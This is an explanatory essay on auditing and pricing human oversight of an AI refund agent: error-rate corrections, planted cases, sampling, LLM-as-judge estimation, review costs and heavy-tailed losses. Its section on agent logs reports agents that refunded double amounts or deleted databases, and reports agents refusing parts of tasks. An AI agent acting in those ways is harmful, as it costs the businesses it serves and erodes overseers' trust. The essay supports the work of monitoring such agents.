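An auditor can also flag refunds that were correct. If she catches a share d of the wrong refunds and flags a share f of the correct ones, the share she flags overall is

m = pd + (1 − p)f, so p = (m − f) ÷ (d − f).

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, adjusts a measured error rate for the auditor's own mistakes. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of wrong refunds, flags 5% of correct ones by mistake, and flags 6.5% of all the refunds she audits. Subtracting the 5% from both 6.5% and 80% gives a corrected error rate of 1.5 ÷ 75, or 2%. A manager who used the uncorrected 6.5% would overestimate the error rate by a factor of more than three.

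The correction removes the bias, but the result can still be too imprecise to use. At a true error rate of 2%, this auditor would flag about 39 of 600 refunds. At 0.2%, she would flag about 31, nearly all of them correct refunds flagged by mistake. Chance alone can move the count by ten in either direction, so she can't reliably tell an error rate that calls for review from one that doesn't. The remedy that takes the least work is a careful second look at the 30 or 40 flagged refunds. If that clears all the correct ones, f falls to zero and the estimate needs adjusting only for the errors she missed.

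The denominator, d − f, is the same difference that determined whether a reviewer was worth using. The smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies chance fluctuations in the count. An auditor who flags good and bad refunds equally often gives no information about p, however many refunds she inspects.

### Planted cases measure the auditor

To use the correction, the shop has to know d, the auditor's catch rate, which it can measure with planted refunds. If she stops 80 of 100 planted refunds, her catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Suppose she also finds errors in 1.6% of the real refunds she audits, with no false flags. The corrected error rate is 2%, and the uncertainty about her catch rate moves it only between 1.8% and 2.3%. The shop still needs a random sample of real refunds to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, because planted refunds measure only the auditor's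 performance.

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted threats on a large scale. *Threat image projection* adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners noticed an average of 88% of the planted threats.

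The figure is hard to interpret if screeners can tell a planted threat from a real one. When 51 of the airport's screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 8% of the bag images but 65% of the images of loose items in a tray.

If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the audit will underestimate the agent's error rate. Suppose an auditor catches 88% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, and finds errors in 1.2% of audited refunds. Dividing 1.2% by 88% gives an estimated error rate of 1.4%, but the true rate is 2%. The shop should therefore base some planted cases on mistakes that someone missed, not only on frauds that the clerk caught easily.

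Planting targets also affects the catch rate it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement in their experiments mainly to planted targets making targets seem more common, rather than to the feedback. The measured catch rate may not hold once the planting stops.

### One finding that stands for a hundred

The shop can audit different kinds of refund at different rates. Suppose it has automatically paid 10,000 refunds, of which 500 were close to the review threshold. It audits 20% of these borderline refunds and 1% of the rest, and the auditor makes no mistakes.

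| Group | Refunds | Audited | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,500 | 95 | 1 | 1.05% | 100 |
| Borderline | 500 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 195 | 5 | 1.2% | 120 |

Five of the 195 audited refunds had errors, a rate of 2.6%. More than half of the audited refunds were borderline, compared with only 5% of all refunds, so the audits must be weighted to estimate the overall rate. Each audited low-risk refund represents 100 refunds, and each audited borderline refund represents five. The one low-risk error and four borderline errors therefore represent an estimated 120 errors, or 1.2% of all refunds. Riz à Porta and colleagues similarly oversampled missed images, which made up a quarter of their sample but only about a tenth of the total, and then corrected for the difference.

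A single finding accounts for 100 of the 120 estimated errors. The estimate would have been 20 if the auditor had found no errors among the low-risk refunds she sampled, and 220 if she had found two. The exact 95% interval for one error in 95 runs from 0.03% to 5.7%, so the low-risk group could contain as few as three errors or more than 500. Because that interval extends far below and far above 0.5%, the audit can't show whether the clerk should be reviewing low-risk refunds.

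To estimate the total number of errors, the shop should have audited more low-risk refunds. At the error rates it found, the best split of 195 audits would have been about 177 low-risk refunds and 18 borderline ones, which would have cut the margin of error by about a quarter. Auditing borderline refunds heavily makes more sense for checking whether the threshold is in the right place. Banks sample transactions just below their alert thresholds for the same reason, a practice called below-the-line testing. Both goals use the same audit hours, so the manager should choose between them before drawing the sample.

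### How many audits are worth buying

An audit is worth paying for if it might change what the shop does next. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 90% chance that 0.2% of low-risk refunds are wrong, and a 10% chance that 2% are. The average is 0.38%, so without more evidence she should keep paying them unreviewed. If the rate is 2%, review by a perfect clerk would save $6 per refund, or $57,000 over the next 9,500 low-risk refunds. She thinks there is a 10% chance of that, so any audit is worth at most $5,700 to her.

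The actual audit costs $1.50 per refund and can mislead her in either direction. If bad luck persuades her to review everything when the rate is 0.2%, she wastes $1.20 on every refund. Allowing for this, and leaving out any money the audit recovers, the average net gains are:

| Random audits | Errors that should trigger review | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 or more | $3,070 |
| 200 | 2 or more | $4,260 |
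| 400 | 4 or more | $4,770 |
| 800 | 7 or more | $4,470 |

About 400 audits is best, though the exact number matters little. The 95 low-risk audits in the stratified example were too few for this decision. The best number depends mainly on how many future refunds the new rule will cover. If the rule covered only 950 refunds, because the shop was about to replace the agent, even an audit of the best size would gain only about $200.

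Almost all of the benefit of auditing comes from better decisions later. The 120 errors estimated from the stratified audit cost the shop $48,000. The auditor found five of them and recovered $500, assuming as before that she could recover a quarter of each loss.

If a mistake can't be undone, the shop can hold a random sample of refunds for inspection before payment instead of inspecting them afterwards. This gives the same kind of information and also stops the errors in the sample. Each inspection costs 50 cents more because the customer has to wait, but catching a wrong refund saves $300 that the shop wouldn't have recovered. If the clerk catches every error, holding the sample is better whenever more than about one refund in 600 is wrong.

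Inspecting refunds beforehand misses errors that show up only later. The bank may report a stolen card after six weeks, or the warehouse may open a returned box and find a brick instead of the product. Suppose 60% of wrong refunds are recognisable after 30 days and 90% after 90 days. An audit at 30 days then has a 60% catch rate, and 600 clean results give a bound of 0.83%. If the clerk checks the same 600 refunds again at 90 days and still finds nothing, the bound falls to 0.55%. She has to recheck the same refunds because some errors in a fresh sample of recent ones would not be recognisable yet.

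Doctors use follow-up in a similar way when they can't justify a risky test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive X-ray of their arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. The same review warns that using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes a scan look more accurate than it is. The shop would make this mistake if it thoroughly investigated every flagged refund but counted unflagged refunds as correct because nobody had complained.

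### Agent logs and AI auditors

An auditor who sees only the final payment can miss how the agent arrived at it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should also read an agent's log, the record of its instructions, reasoning and tool calls. They list failures that reading logs has exposed, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. When evaluators are looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, they advise designing the search to miss as few as possible, because people can quickly discard false alarms.

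Nobody can read every log, so most teams search them automatically first, but people still have to read some of them. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for runs in which an agent had refused part of a task, using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search found a few cases, but reading the logs turned up clear refusals that contained none of the words. They recommend oversampling rare but important categories. This is a good way to find problems, but a team would have to reweight the sample before estimating an error rate from it.

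The selection problem can return when people check an automated search by reading only the logs it flagged. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that evaluates agents, checked a sample of the logs that an AI tool had flagged. This is a sound way to measure how many of the flags were right, but measuring how many bad runs the tool missed would also require a random sample of the logs it didn't flag.

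*Prediction-powered inference* combines an AI model's verdicts on every case with human verdicts on a random sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a version that, for the refund shop, becomes

estimated error rate = error rate people find in the sample + λ × (model's flag rate on all refunds − model's flag rate in the sample).

The weight λ reflects how closely the model's flags track real errors. Suppose a model flags 1.5% of all 10,000 refunds. In a random sample of 600, it flags 12 refunds (2%) and people find 9 errors (1.5%). Because the sample has a larger share of flagged refunds than the full set, the formula lowers the estimated error rate, from 1.5% to 1.17% when λ is 0.66.

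How much the model helps depends on its false alarm rate. If 1.2% of refunds are wrong and the model catches 80% of them while flagging 0.5% of correct ones, 600 human audits combined with the model are about as informative as 1,250 audits without it. If it flags 5% of correct refunds, they are only as informative as about 680. A poor model adds little precision, but it doesn't bias the estimate because people still judge a random sample.

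The Rogan–Gladen correction also works with an AI auditor, and it may need fewer new human verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that d and f measured on one set of cases remain valid for a different mix of cases if the model's verdicts depend only on whether a case is correct. Prediction-powered inference can become biased when the mix changes.

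Fiedler shows that condition can fail badly. When Mistral Large graded biology answers from two other models, the equivalent of d − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In his case study, a comparison that applied the same corrections to both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. In his simulations, prediction-powered inference with fresh human labels for each model performed much better. The shop should therefore collect new human verdicts after each update to the refund agent, even if the AI auditor hasn't changed.

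The shop also has to be careful about how it picks the refunds that people audit. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label next. An auditor who finds a forged receipt should look at similar refunds, but the shop should keep them out of the random sample it uses to estimate the error rate.

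## How can harm and reviewers' time be measured on one scale?

The shop can learn from random audits how often its agent is wrong, but the review threshold also depends on what a mistake and a review cost. With a perfect clerk the threshold is c/L. Since only the ratio matters, the shop could measure both in minutes instead of dollars. At $30 an hour, a $2 review equals four minutes of a clerk's time and a $400 loss equals 800 minutes, so the threshold is still 0.5%. A manager who can't put a dollar value on a leaked customer record may still be able to say that preventing one is worth a week of a clerk's work.

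If the clerk makes mistakes, V matters too, but multiplying all three amounts by the same number still doesn't change the threshold. The scale can also be fairly rough, because a ratio that is wrong by a factor of two moves the threshold only to 0.25% or 1%.

### What a review costs

Employing a clerk costs more than her wage because the employer also pays for benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that benefits made up 30.0% of what private US employers paid for labour in June 2026. The Bureau puts the median wage of customer service representatives at $21.53 an hour in May 2025. If benefits are also 30.0% of the cost of employing them, an hour of work costs $30.76 and a three-minute review costs $1.54, close to the shop's $1.50. This leaves out the clerk's desk, her software and the time she spends waiting for work. If she reviews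 for only three-quarters of her paid hours, a three-minute review costs $2.05.

A reviewer whose main job is something else also needs time to return to that work after a review, and estimates of that time vary enormously. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people took an extra 485 to 639 milliseconds to resume a task made up of a few short steps, depending on when they were interrupted. At $30 an hour, that delay costs about half a cent. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* confirms the delay but reports no rise in errors. Some earlier studies, which used tasks with longer sequences of steps, did find more errors.

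Interruptions can add much more time to longer tasks. Conard and Marsh (2010), in *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time*, timed 110 students on a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle, stopping the clock during interruptions. Uninterrupted students finished 26% faster than those who had one four-minute interruption and 30% faster than those who had four one-minute interruptions. On a 20-minute puzzle, one interruption would add roughly five to seven minutes. At $54.00 an hour, the average cost of a full-time private-sector worker in June 2026, that time would cost $4.50 to $6.30, more than the whole refund review. The difference between one interruption and four could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that grouping approval requests would save time.

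*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found the opposite effect on speed. Its participants finished interrupted tasks sooner, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. A measure of time alone would have counted the interruptions as a benefit. Neither experiment is a replication of the other, and the type of task may explain the difference. Conard and Marsh cite a 2007 review in which most studies found that interruptions slowed people down, along with several studies of simple or boring tasks in which people made up the time by working faster afterwards.

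After an interruption at work, people may also drift into other things before they return to their task. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, call this a chain of diversion. They logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people, who received an average of 3.74 email and chat alerts an hour. They couldn't tell from the logs whether an alert had caused a switch, so they attributed a switch to an alert if it came within 15 seconds of the alert. The refund clerk probably loses almost no time resuming other work, because reviewing refunds is the clerk's job. For a developer who has to approve an agent's commands while programming, several minutes is a reasonable starting guess until the company has its own measurements.

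Delay is harder to price than labour. The shop's figure of 50 cents per refund would be right if the wait drove away one customer in 40 and each lost customer was worth $20 in goodwill. The shop could test this by delaying a random sample of refunds and counting how many customers order again, though it would need thousands of customers to detect such a small effect. The US Department of Transportation has published guidance on valuing travel delays since 1997, with different values for different categories of travel. The shop could likewise price delay higher for a customer owed $900 than for one owed $5.

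### McKinsey's figure for the cost of oversight

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of an AI agent's variable running costs for typical customer-service tasks in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20% to 25%. Variable costs exclude cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. The publication includes no sample or method. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cited the oversight figure as McKinsey's finding for "a banking customer-service agent", although McKinsey's range doesn't describe one particular agent.

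McKinsey's other figures allow a very rough estimate of the cost per review. In its example of an agent that signs up new bank customers, going from 2,500 customers a year to 5,000 adds about $5,000 in costs, or $2 per customer. If oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of that $2, and people review 10% to 20% of cases, as McKinsey expects for this kind of work, each review costs between $7 and $15. With L at $400, the threshold would be between 1.75% and 3.75%. This calculation gives only an order of magnitude because it combines figures for different tasks, but it suggests that $2 per review is too low when the reviewers are risk specialists.

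A bank that spends a large share of an agent's running cost on oversight isn't necessarily reviewing too much. If a run costs 50 cents in tokens and $1.50 in oversight, oversight is 75% of the cost. If token prices halve, oversight's share rises to 86%, even though the bank does the same reviews.

### What four kinds of mistake cost

| Mistake | Has a market price | Needs an estimate | Resists pricing |
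|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | The money paid out | Staff time spent on recovery | Fairness to honest customers |
| Deleted database | Engineers' wages, new storage | Recovery time, lost sales | Records that nobody can recreate |
| Leaked customer record | Lawyers, notification letters | Claims, fines, lost customers | Privacy, trust |
| Unsafe medical advice | Treatment | Probability and severity of injury | The patient's trust and right to an informed choice |

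The wrong refund is the easiest. A payment of $340 and two hours of staff time at $30 make up the shop's $400.

When a database is deleted, the largest unknown is usually how long recovery will take. Suppose the shop makes $500 an hour in profit, and three engineers, each paid $54 an hour, need six hours to restore a backup. The loss is $3,972. If a developer needs two minutes to check a command and five to get back to work, a review costs $6.30 and the threshold is 0.16%. Without a backup, the shop might close for ten days and lose $120,000 in profit alone, which would lower the threshold to about 0.005%. Testing the backup could therefore be worth more than adding reviews.

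There are many published figures for the cost of a data breach, but they are poor estimates of the cost of leaking a single record. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives a worldwide average of $4.99 million per breach, 63% of which came from lost business and from detecting and escalating the breach. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) puts the US average at about $11.5 million. The study covered 602 breached organisations, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored, analysed and published it.

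According to IBM figures quoted by the data-security company BigID (2025), each compromised customer record cost $160 worldwide in 2025. The cost was $166 when the breach involved AI tools that staff used without approval, which matches ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) gives 2026 averages of 255 million rupees and 39,500 records, or about 6,456 rupees per record, well below $160.

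The average cost per record in a large breach doesn't show what leaking one more record would cost. Investigating a leak of one record might take nearly as long as investigating a leak of a hundred. At $160 per record, a $2 review is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above 1.25%, but if every leak triggers a $4,000 investigation, the threshold is below 0.05%. These dollar amounts also cover only the company's costs, which may never include the harm to a customer whose violent former partner learns her address.

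For medical advice, the most useful official figure is the *value of a statistical life*, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current estimate for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Department updates the figure for changes in prices and real incomes, and the 2012 figure was $9.1 million. The Department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also assigns comparable values to injuries.

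Suppose one in 10,000 people who receive a pharmacy agent's wrong advice dies of it. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the loss from deaths alone is $1,420 per wrong answer, and if a pharmacist's review costs $10, the threshold for review is a 0.7% chance of error. The Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) set a value of $5.8 million and required analysts to repeat their calculations with $3.2 million and $8.4 million. Varying today's value by the same proportions would put the pharmacy's threshold between about 0.5% and 1.3%. The estimated death rate matters more, because if one person in 1,000 dies instead of one in 10,000, the threshold falls from 0.7% to 0.07%.

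Experts disagree about these values too. When the US consumer safety agency proposed doubling the figure for children, the economist W. Kip Viscusi commented that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach (Federal Register, 2026).

### Finding the ratio from people's choices

Many systems use a ratio that someone simply picked. In Turan's simulation of a coding agent, allowing an action that should have been blocked is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and allowing one that merely needed approval is weighted five times as heavily. With these ratios, the system should escalate when the probability that an action should be blocked is above 2%, or the probability that it merely needs approval is above about 17%. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio was a choice and that a smaller one would weaken the finding that the system should escalate almost everything.

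A manager can instead be asked how many unnecessary reviews they would accept to stop one wrong refund. If the answer is 200, the shop's ratio is 200 to 1. The question is easy to ask, but people have little practice with it, and their answers can depend on the wording. One way to test for this is to ask separately about stopping 10 wrong refunds and stopping 100. If the manager accepts 2,000 reviews in both cases, the answers imply ratios of 200 to 1 and 20 to 1, and there is little reason to trust either one.

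The shop can estimate L from past decisions instead of asking hypothetical questions, but it has to choose the right decisions. A manager's decision to send a refund to review is evidence about L/c. The clerk's verdict is evidence about L/V, because the shop has already paid for the review by then. If the clerk starts rejecting refunds when they look 10% likely to be wrong, she is treating a wrong payment as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. With V at $20, this implies that L is $180.

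This inference assumes that the clerk weighed the two mistakes against each other. A clerk who approves everything out of habit would appear to think that wrong payments cost nothing. The same inference would suggest that the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command didn't mind losing files, but many of them may not have read the command. Before using past approvals, the shop should check that they vary with the amount at stake and that the clerk opened the order record. Reviewers also differ in what they consider safe. When Turan had language models play three kinds of reviewer, the pragmatic one labelled 87 of 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45.

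Insurance premiums can help estimate harm because insurers lose money if they set them too low. Suppose an insurer charges $3,000 a year to cover a deleted database and expects to pay out 60% of that, or $1,800, in claims. The implied loss per deletion is $90,000 if a deletion happens once in 50 years, and $180,000 if it happens once in 100 years. The premium alone can't settle which is right, because it reflects only the product of probability and loss. Policies also cap payments and exclude many harms, including most damage to trust. A discount for using an approval gate would be more informative. If the insurer took $1,000 off the premium and the gate held 500 commands a year for review, each review would be worth $2 in insured losses prevented.

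### Which refund decisions depend on L

The shop may not need a precise figure. Suppose it knows only that a wrong refund costs between $100 and $4,000. With a perfect clerk and a $2 review, the threshold then ranges from 2% down to 0.05%.

| Error probability | L = $100 | L = $400 | L = $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 0.1% | Pay | Pay | Review |
| 1% | Pay | Review | Review |
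| 3% | Review | Review | Review |
| 95% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the decisions for 0.1% and 1% depend on L. The ordinary refund, at 2%, is exactly at the threshold if L is $100 and should be reviewed if L is higher.

L matters more when the clerk makes mistakes. If she catches 80% of wrong refunds and rejects 5% of correct ones, review is best for error probabilities between 3.7% and 44% when L is $100, between 0.93% and 17% when L is $400, and between 0.09% and 2.1% when L is $4,000. The shop should therefore pay a refund with a 3% error probability when L is $100, review it when L is $400, and refuse it when L is $4,000. A manager who raises L to be cautious, expecting more reviews, may get more refusals instead.

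Getting better information about L, for example through an audit, is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 60% chance that L is $100, a 30% chance that it is $400 and a 10% chance that it is $4,000. The average is $580, and with a perfect clerk the shop should use this average for now, provided the loss has a stable average. For a refund with a 1% error probability, the expected loss is $5.80, so the shop should review it. If L turned out to be $100, the expected loss would be only $1, and the shop would save $1 per refund by skipping the $2 review. There is a 60% chance of this, so knowing L is worth 60 cents per refund. It is worth 20 cents at an error probability of 0.1%, and nothing at 0.02% or 3%, where the decision is the same for all three values of L.

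If the shop handles 200 refunds a day at 1%, knowing L would save an average of $120 a day. Having an accountant spend two days tracing the full cost of past mistakes would cost $864 at $54 an hour. If that work determined L, it would pay for itself in about seven days.

### Harms that people refuse to trade

Some people object to putting certain harms on this scale. They may think a patient's life and a pharmacist's minutes have no common measure, so any exchange rate between them is arbitrary. Others may accept the arithmetic but think the trade is wrong, because the company saves money while the patient bears the risk without having agreed to it.

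The usual reply is that every staffing level implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone calculates it. Suppose another reviewer would cost the pharmacy $432 a day and prevent one death every 20,000 working days, or $8.64 million per death prevented. If the pharmacy can afford the reviewer but doesn't hire one, it is acting as if preventing a death were worth less than $8.64 million. The Department of Transportation's figure would justify the expense.

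This is a good reply to anyone who wants unlimited review, because no company has unlimited staff. It is a much weaker reply to someone who thinks the agent shouldn't give dosage advice at all, because the pharmacy can leave that work to pharmacists, though it has to weigh what that costs. The pharmacy may also owe its patients more than its staffing level shows it is willing to pay for.

Fixed limits can address part of the objection. A company first rules out certain actions or caps their risk, then uses expected loss to choose among the remaining policies. For example, it might forbid the agent to change a dose without a pharmacist's approval, however low the probability of error. According to the letter in The Business Times, a checkpoint may also be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

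A numerical limit on harm still implies a price for preventing it. Suppose the shop's agent sends 10,000 messages a month. If 1,000 have a 0.2% chance of leaking a customer record and 9,000 have a 0.005% chance, the shop should expect 2.45 leaks. At $160 per leak, even a risky message has an expected loss of only 32 cents, so a $2 review isn't worthwhile. If the shop sets a limit of one expected leak a month, a perfect reviewer has to check 725 of the risky messages, at a cost of $1,000 per leak prevented. Lowering the limit to 0.4 would mean checking all the risky messages and 1,000 of the others, and preventing a leak among those others costs $40,000. The manager may decide that customers' privacy justifies the stricter limit, but she should know this price before she sets it.

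## When do rare, very large or permanent harms defeat the calculation?

When the manager averaged three possible values of L to get $580, she assumed that the loss had a stable average. This is reasonable for refunds, because a wrong payment is rarely much larger than the price of the goods. It is less safe for an agent with broader powers. Suppose the shop lets a second agent run commands on its servers. Most of this agent's mistakes would take a few hours to fix, but one could erase the shop's records of every order.

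Statisticians often describe such losses with a *Pareto distribution*. If every mistake costs at least $100, the probability that a mistake costs more than x dollars is (100/x)^α, where α is the *tail index*. A lower index means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is

$100 × α ÷ (α − 1).

With an index of 1.1, the average mistake costs $1,100. Half of all mistakes cost less than $188 and only 0.6% cost more than $10,000, but the portion of losses beyond $10,000 accounts for $631 of the average, or 57%. Capping each loss at $10,000 would lower the average to $469. With a perfect reviewer and a $2 review, the threshold is 0.18% without the cap and 0.43% with it.

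At an index of 1 or below, the average is infinite, so c/L has no meaning as a threshold. The effect of a ceiling on each loss depends heavily on the index:

| Largest possible loss | Average, index 1.5 | Average, index 1.1 | Average, index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $280 | $469 | $1,094 |
| $1 million | $298 | $702 | $5,050 |
| $100 million | $300 | $849 | $20,800 |
| No limit | $300 | $1,100 | Infinite |

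Real losses are finite because the world has a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept this but warn that simply bounding the model can give varying or misleading results. In the last column, an analyst who assumes a ceiling of $100 million instead of $1 million gets an average four times as high. Setting the ceiling at what the shop owns would leave out any further losses, which its customers would bear.

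### Why past incidents understate the average

Suppose the server agent's losses have an index of 1.1 and the shop has records of 100 past mistakes. There is a 53% chance that none of them cost more than $10,000, in which case their average will be about $408, almost the same as the refund agent's L of $400. The manager would then set the threshold at 0.49%, nearly three times too high, and nothing in her records would look wrong. More data helps little. With 1,000 past mistakes, there is a 61% chance that none cost more than $100,000, and the average would then be about $549, half the true figure.

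*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a similar figure for the "80/20" distribution, in which 92% of observations fall below the true average. It also explains why the worst loss so far is a poor guide to the worst loss to come. The worst flood on record must itself have broken an earlier record, so a town that builds its levees only to that height may still be flooded. According to *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), it takes over a billion observations from an 80/20 distribution to estimate the average loss as reliably as 30 observations from a bell curve.

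A better method is to estimate the tail index, α, from all the incidents and calculate the average from that. Small losses then help, because they show how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. But when α is close to 1, a small change in it changes the average a lot. If 100 incidents give an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.3, so the average could be anything from about $430 to infinity. The shop would need more than 460 incidents to rule out an infinite average, even if the losses followed a Pareto distribution exactly.

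*Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (Taleb, 2016) proves that uncertainty about the index also raises the average. An index of 1.1 gives an average of $1,100, but if the index is equally likely to be 1.05 or 1.15, the average is $1,433, the mean of $2,100 and $767. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) points out that the predicted average is infinite if the analyst leaves any probability on an index of 1 or below. The analyst can exclude such values in advance, but the predicted average is then finite because of that choice and not because of the data.

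### Cyber losses, bank losses and agents

Estimates of the index from real losses fall on both sides of 1. Chen and Wang describe a 2004 study of banks' operational losses, which come from failures of staff, systems and procedures. The study's estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so. For cyber losses, Chen and Wang cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) likewise found that losses had an infinite average in most business sectors between 2008 and 2020, and suggested that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

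*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a less extreme result in a set of cybercrime complaints, most of them about fraud. It reports a "tail index" of 0.81 to 0.85, but defines this as the inverse of α, so the comparable values of α are 1.17 to 1.24. With a minimum loss of $100, those values would give an average loss between about $520 and $690. Using 0.81 as α in the Pareto formula would wrongly give an infinite average.

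Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimate in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to find more than 150 incidents with several victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. With each tenfold increase in size, incidents became five to seven times less likely, which implies an index of about 0.70 to 0.85. They expect an incident 100 times as large as the biggest in those years about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

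Henderson and colleagues measured an incident's size by its number of victims, because insurance claims omit losses below the deductible or above the policy limit. The four known catastrophes in their data were all among the ten incidents with the most victims, so the measure is reasonable but rough. It also covers losses across many companies at once, whereas the shop needs to estimate the loss from a single mistake by its own agent.

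Other models avoid infinite averages by using a different loss distribution. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) models cyber losses with a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite average, but acknowledges that this understates the extreme tail. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) argues for taking infinite averages seriously, but concedes that nobody can be sure any real dataset came from a model with an infinite average.

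There is hardly any loss data for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses scenarios to set the size of losses because systematic records of insurance claims for agents don't yet exist. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that such records would become outdated quickly, because agents are taking on longer tasks and the worst incidents seem to be getting worse. They cite chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 and lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They add that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at many businesses at once. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which benefits if businesses worry about these risks, but the lack of data is not in dispute.

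### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Economists have argued about a similar problem in climate policy. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much a society should give up today to have a little more in an uncertain future. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and in his model its value rises without limit as their consumption falls towards zero.

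If society knew how widely future outcomes could vary, a bell curve would make disasters rare enough to keep the expected worth of that extra dollar finite. But society has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for error in the estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with a heavier tail, like the Pareto's. As disasters get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than the worth of an extra dollar rises, so the expected worth is infinite. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number of them makes the expected worth finite. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*.

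He removed the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to what society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If society would pay 100 times annual consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1%. Under the theorem, the expected worth grows without limit as the amount society would pay rises. The answer therefore depends on a number nobody knows, just as the shop's average depended on the assumed ceiling.

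Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions:

- It requires zero consumption to be infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision.
- It requires an uncertain quantity with no upper limit. Nordhaus thought that ice-core records put a secure upper limit on how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles.
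- It requires a very heavy tail. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, the index for large falls in output per person was about 4.2, or 2.4 for the very worst. By his simplified formula, even the lower figure would cause trouble only if people were considerably more averse to risk than Weitzman himself assumed.

The third objection doesn't fully answer Weitzman, because something worse than any past war or slump could still happen. Nordhaus also distinguished *weak tail dominance*, in which rare events strongly affect the answer but it eventually settles, from *strong tail dominance*, in which the answer never settles. The server agent's average shows weak dominance at an index of 1.1 and strong dominance at 0.7.

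He also points out that the theorem measures how bad the future might be but doesn't compare policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their size would not affect which policy to choose. Likewise, a huge loss counts in favour of human review only to the extent that the reviewer would prevent it.

Weitzman allowed an exception where there is good reason to think total damage is limited, for example because the risk affects only a small part of what someone owns. A refund agent with a fixed budget meets that condition. But the exception wouldn't cover every AI system, since Weitzman also listed "runaway computer systems" among a few dangers that might rival extreme climate change.

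### Actions that can't be taken back

The calculation can go wrong even when a permanent loss is neither enormous nor hard to estimate, because it treats delay only as a loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, also in 1974, showed that waiting has value when an action is irreversible and the decision-maker will learn more later. Their standard example is building on wild land. Leaving the land alone keeps the option of building later, but nobody can restore it after building if it turns out to be precious.

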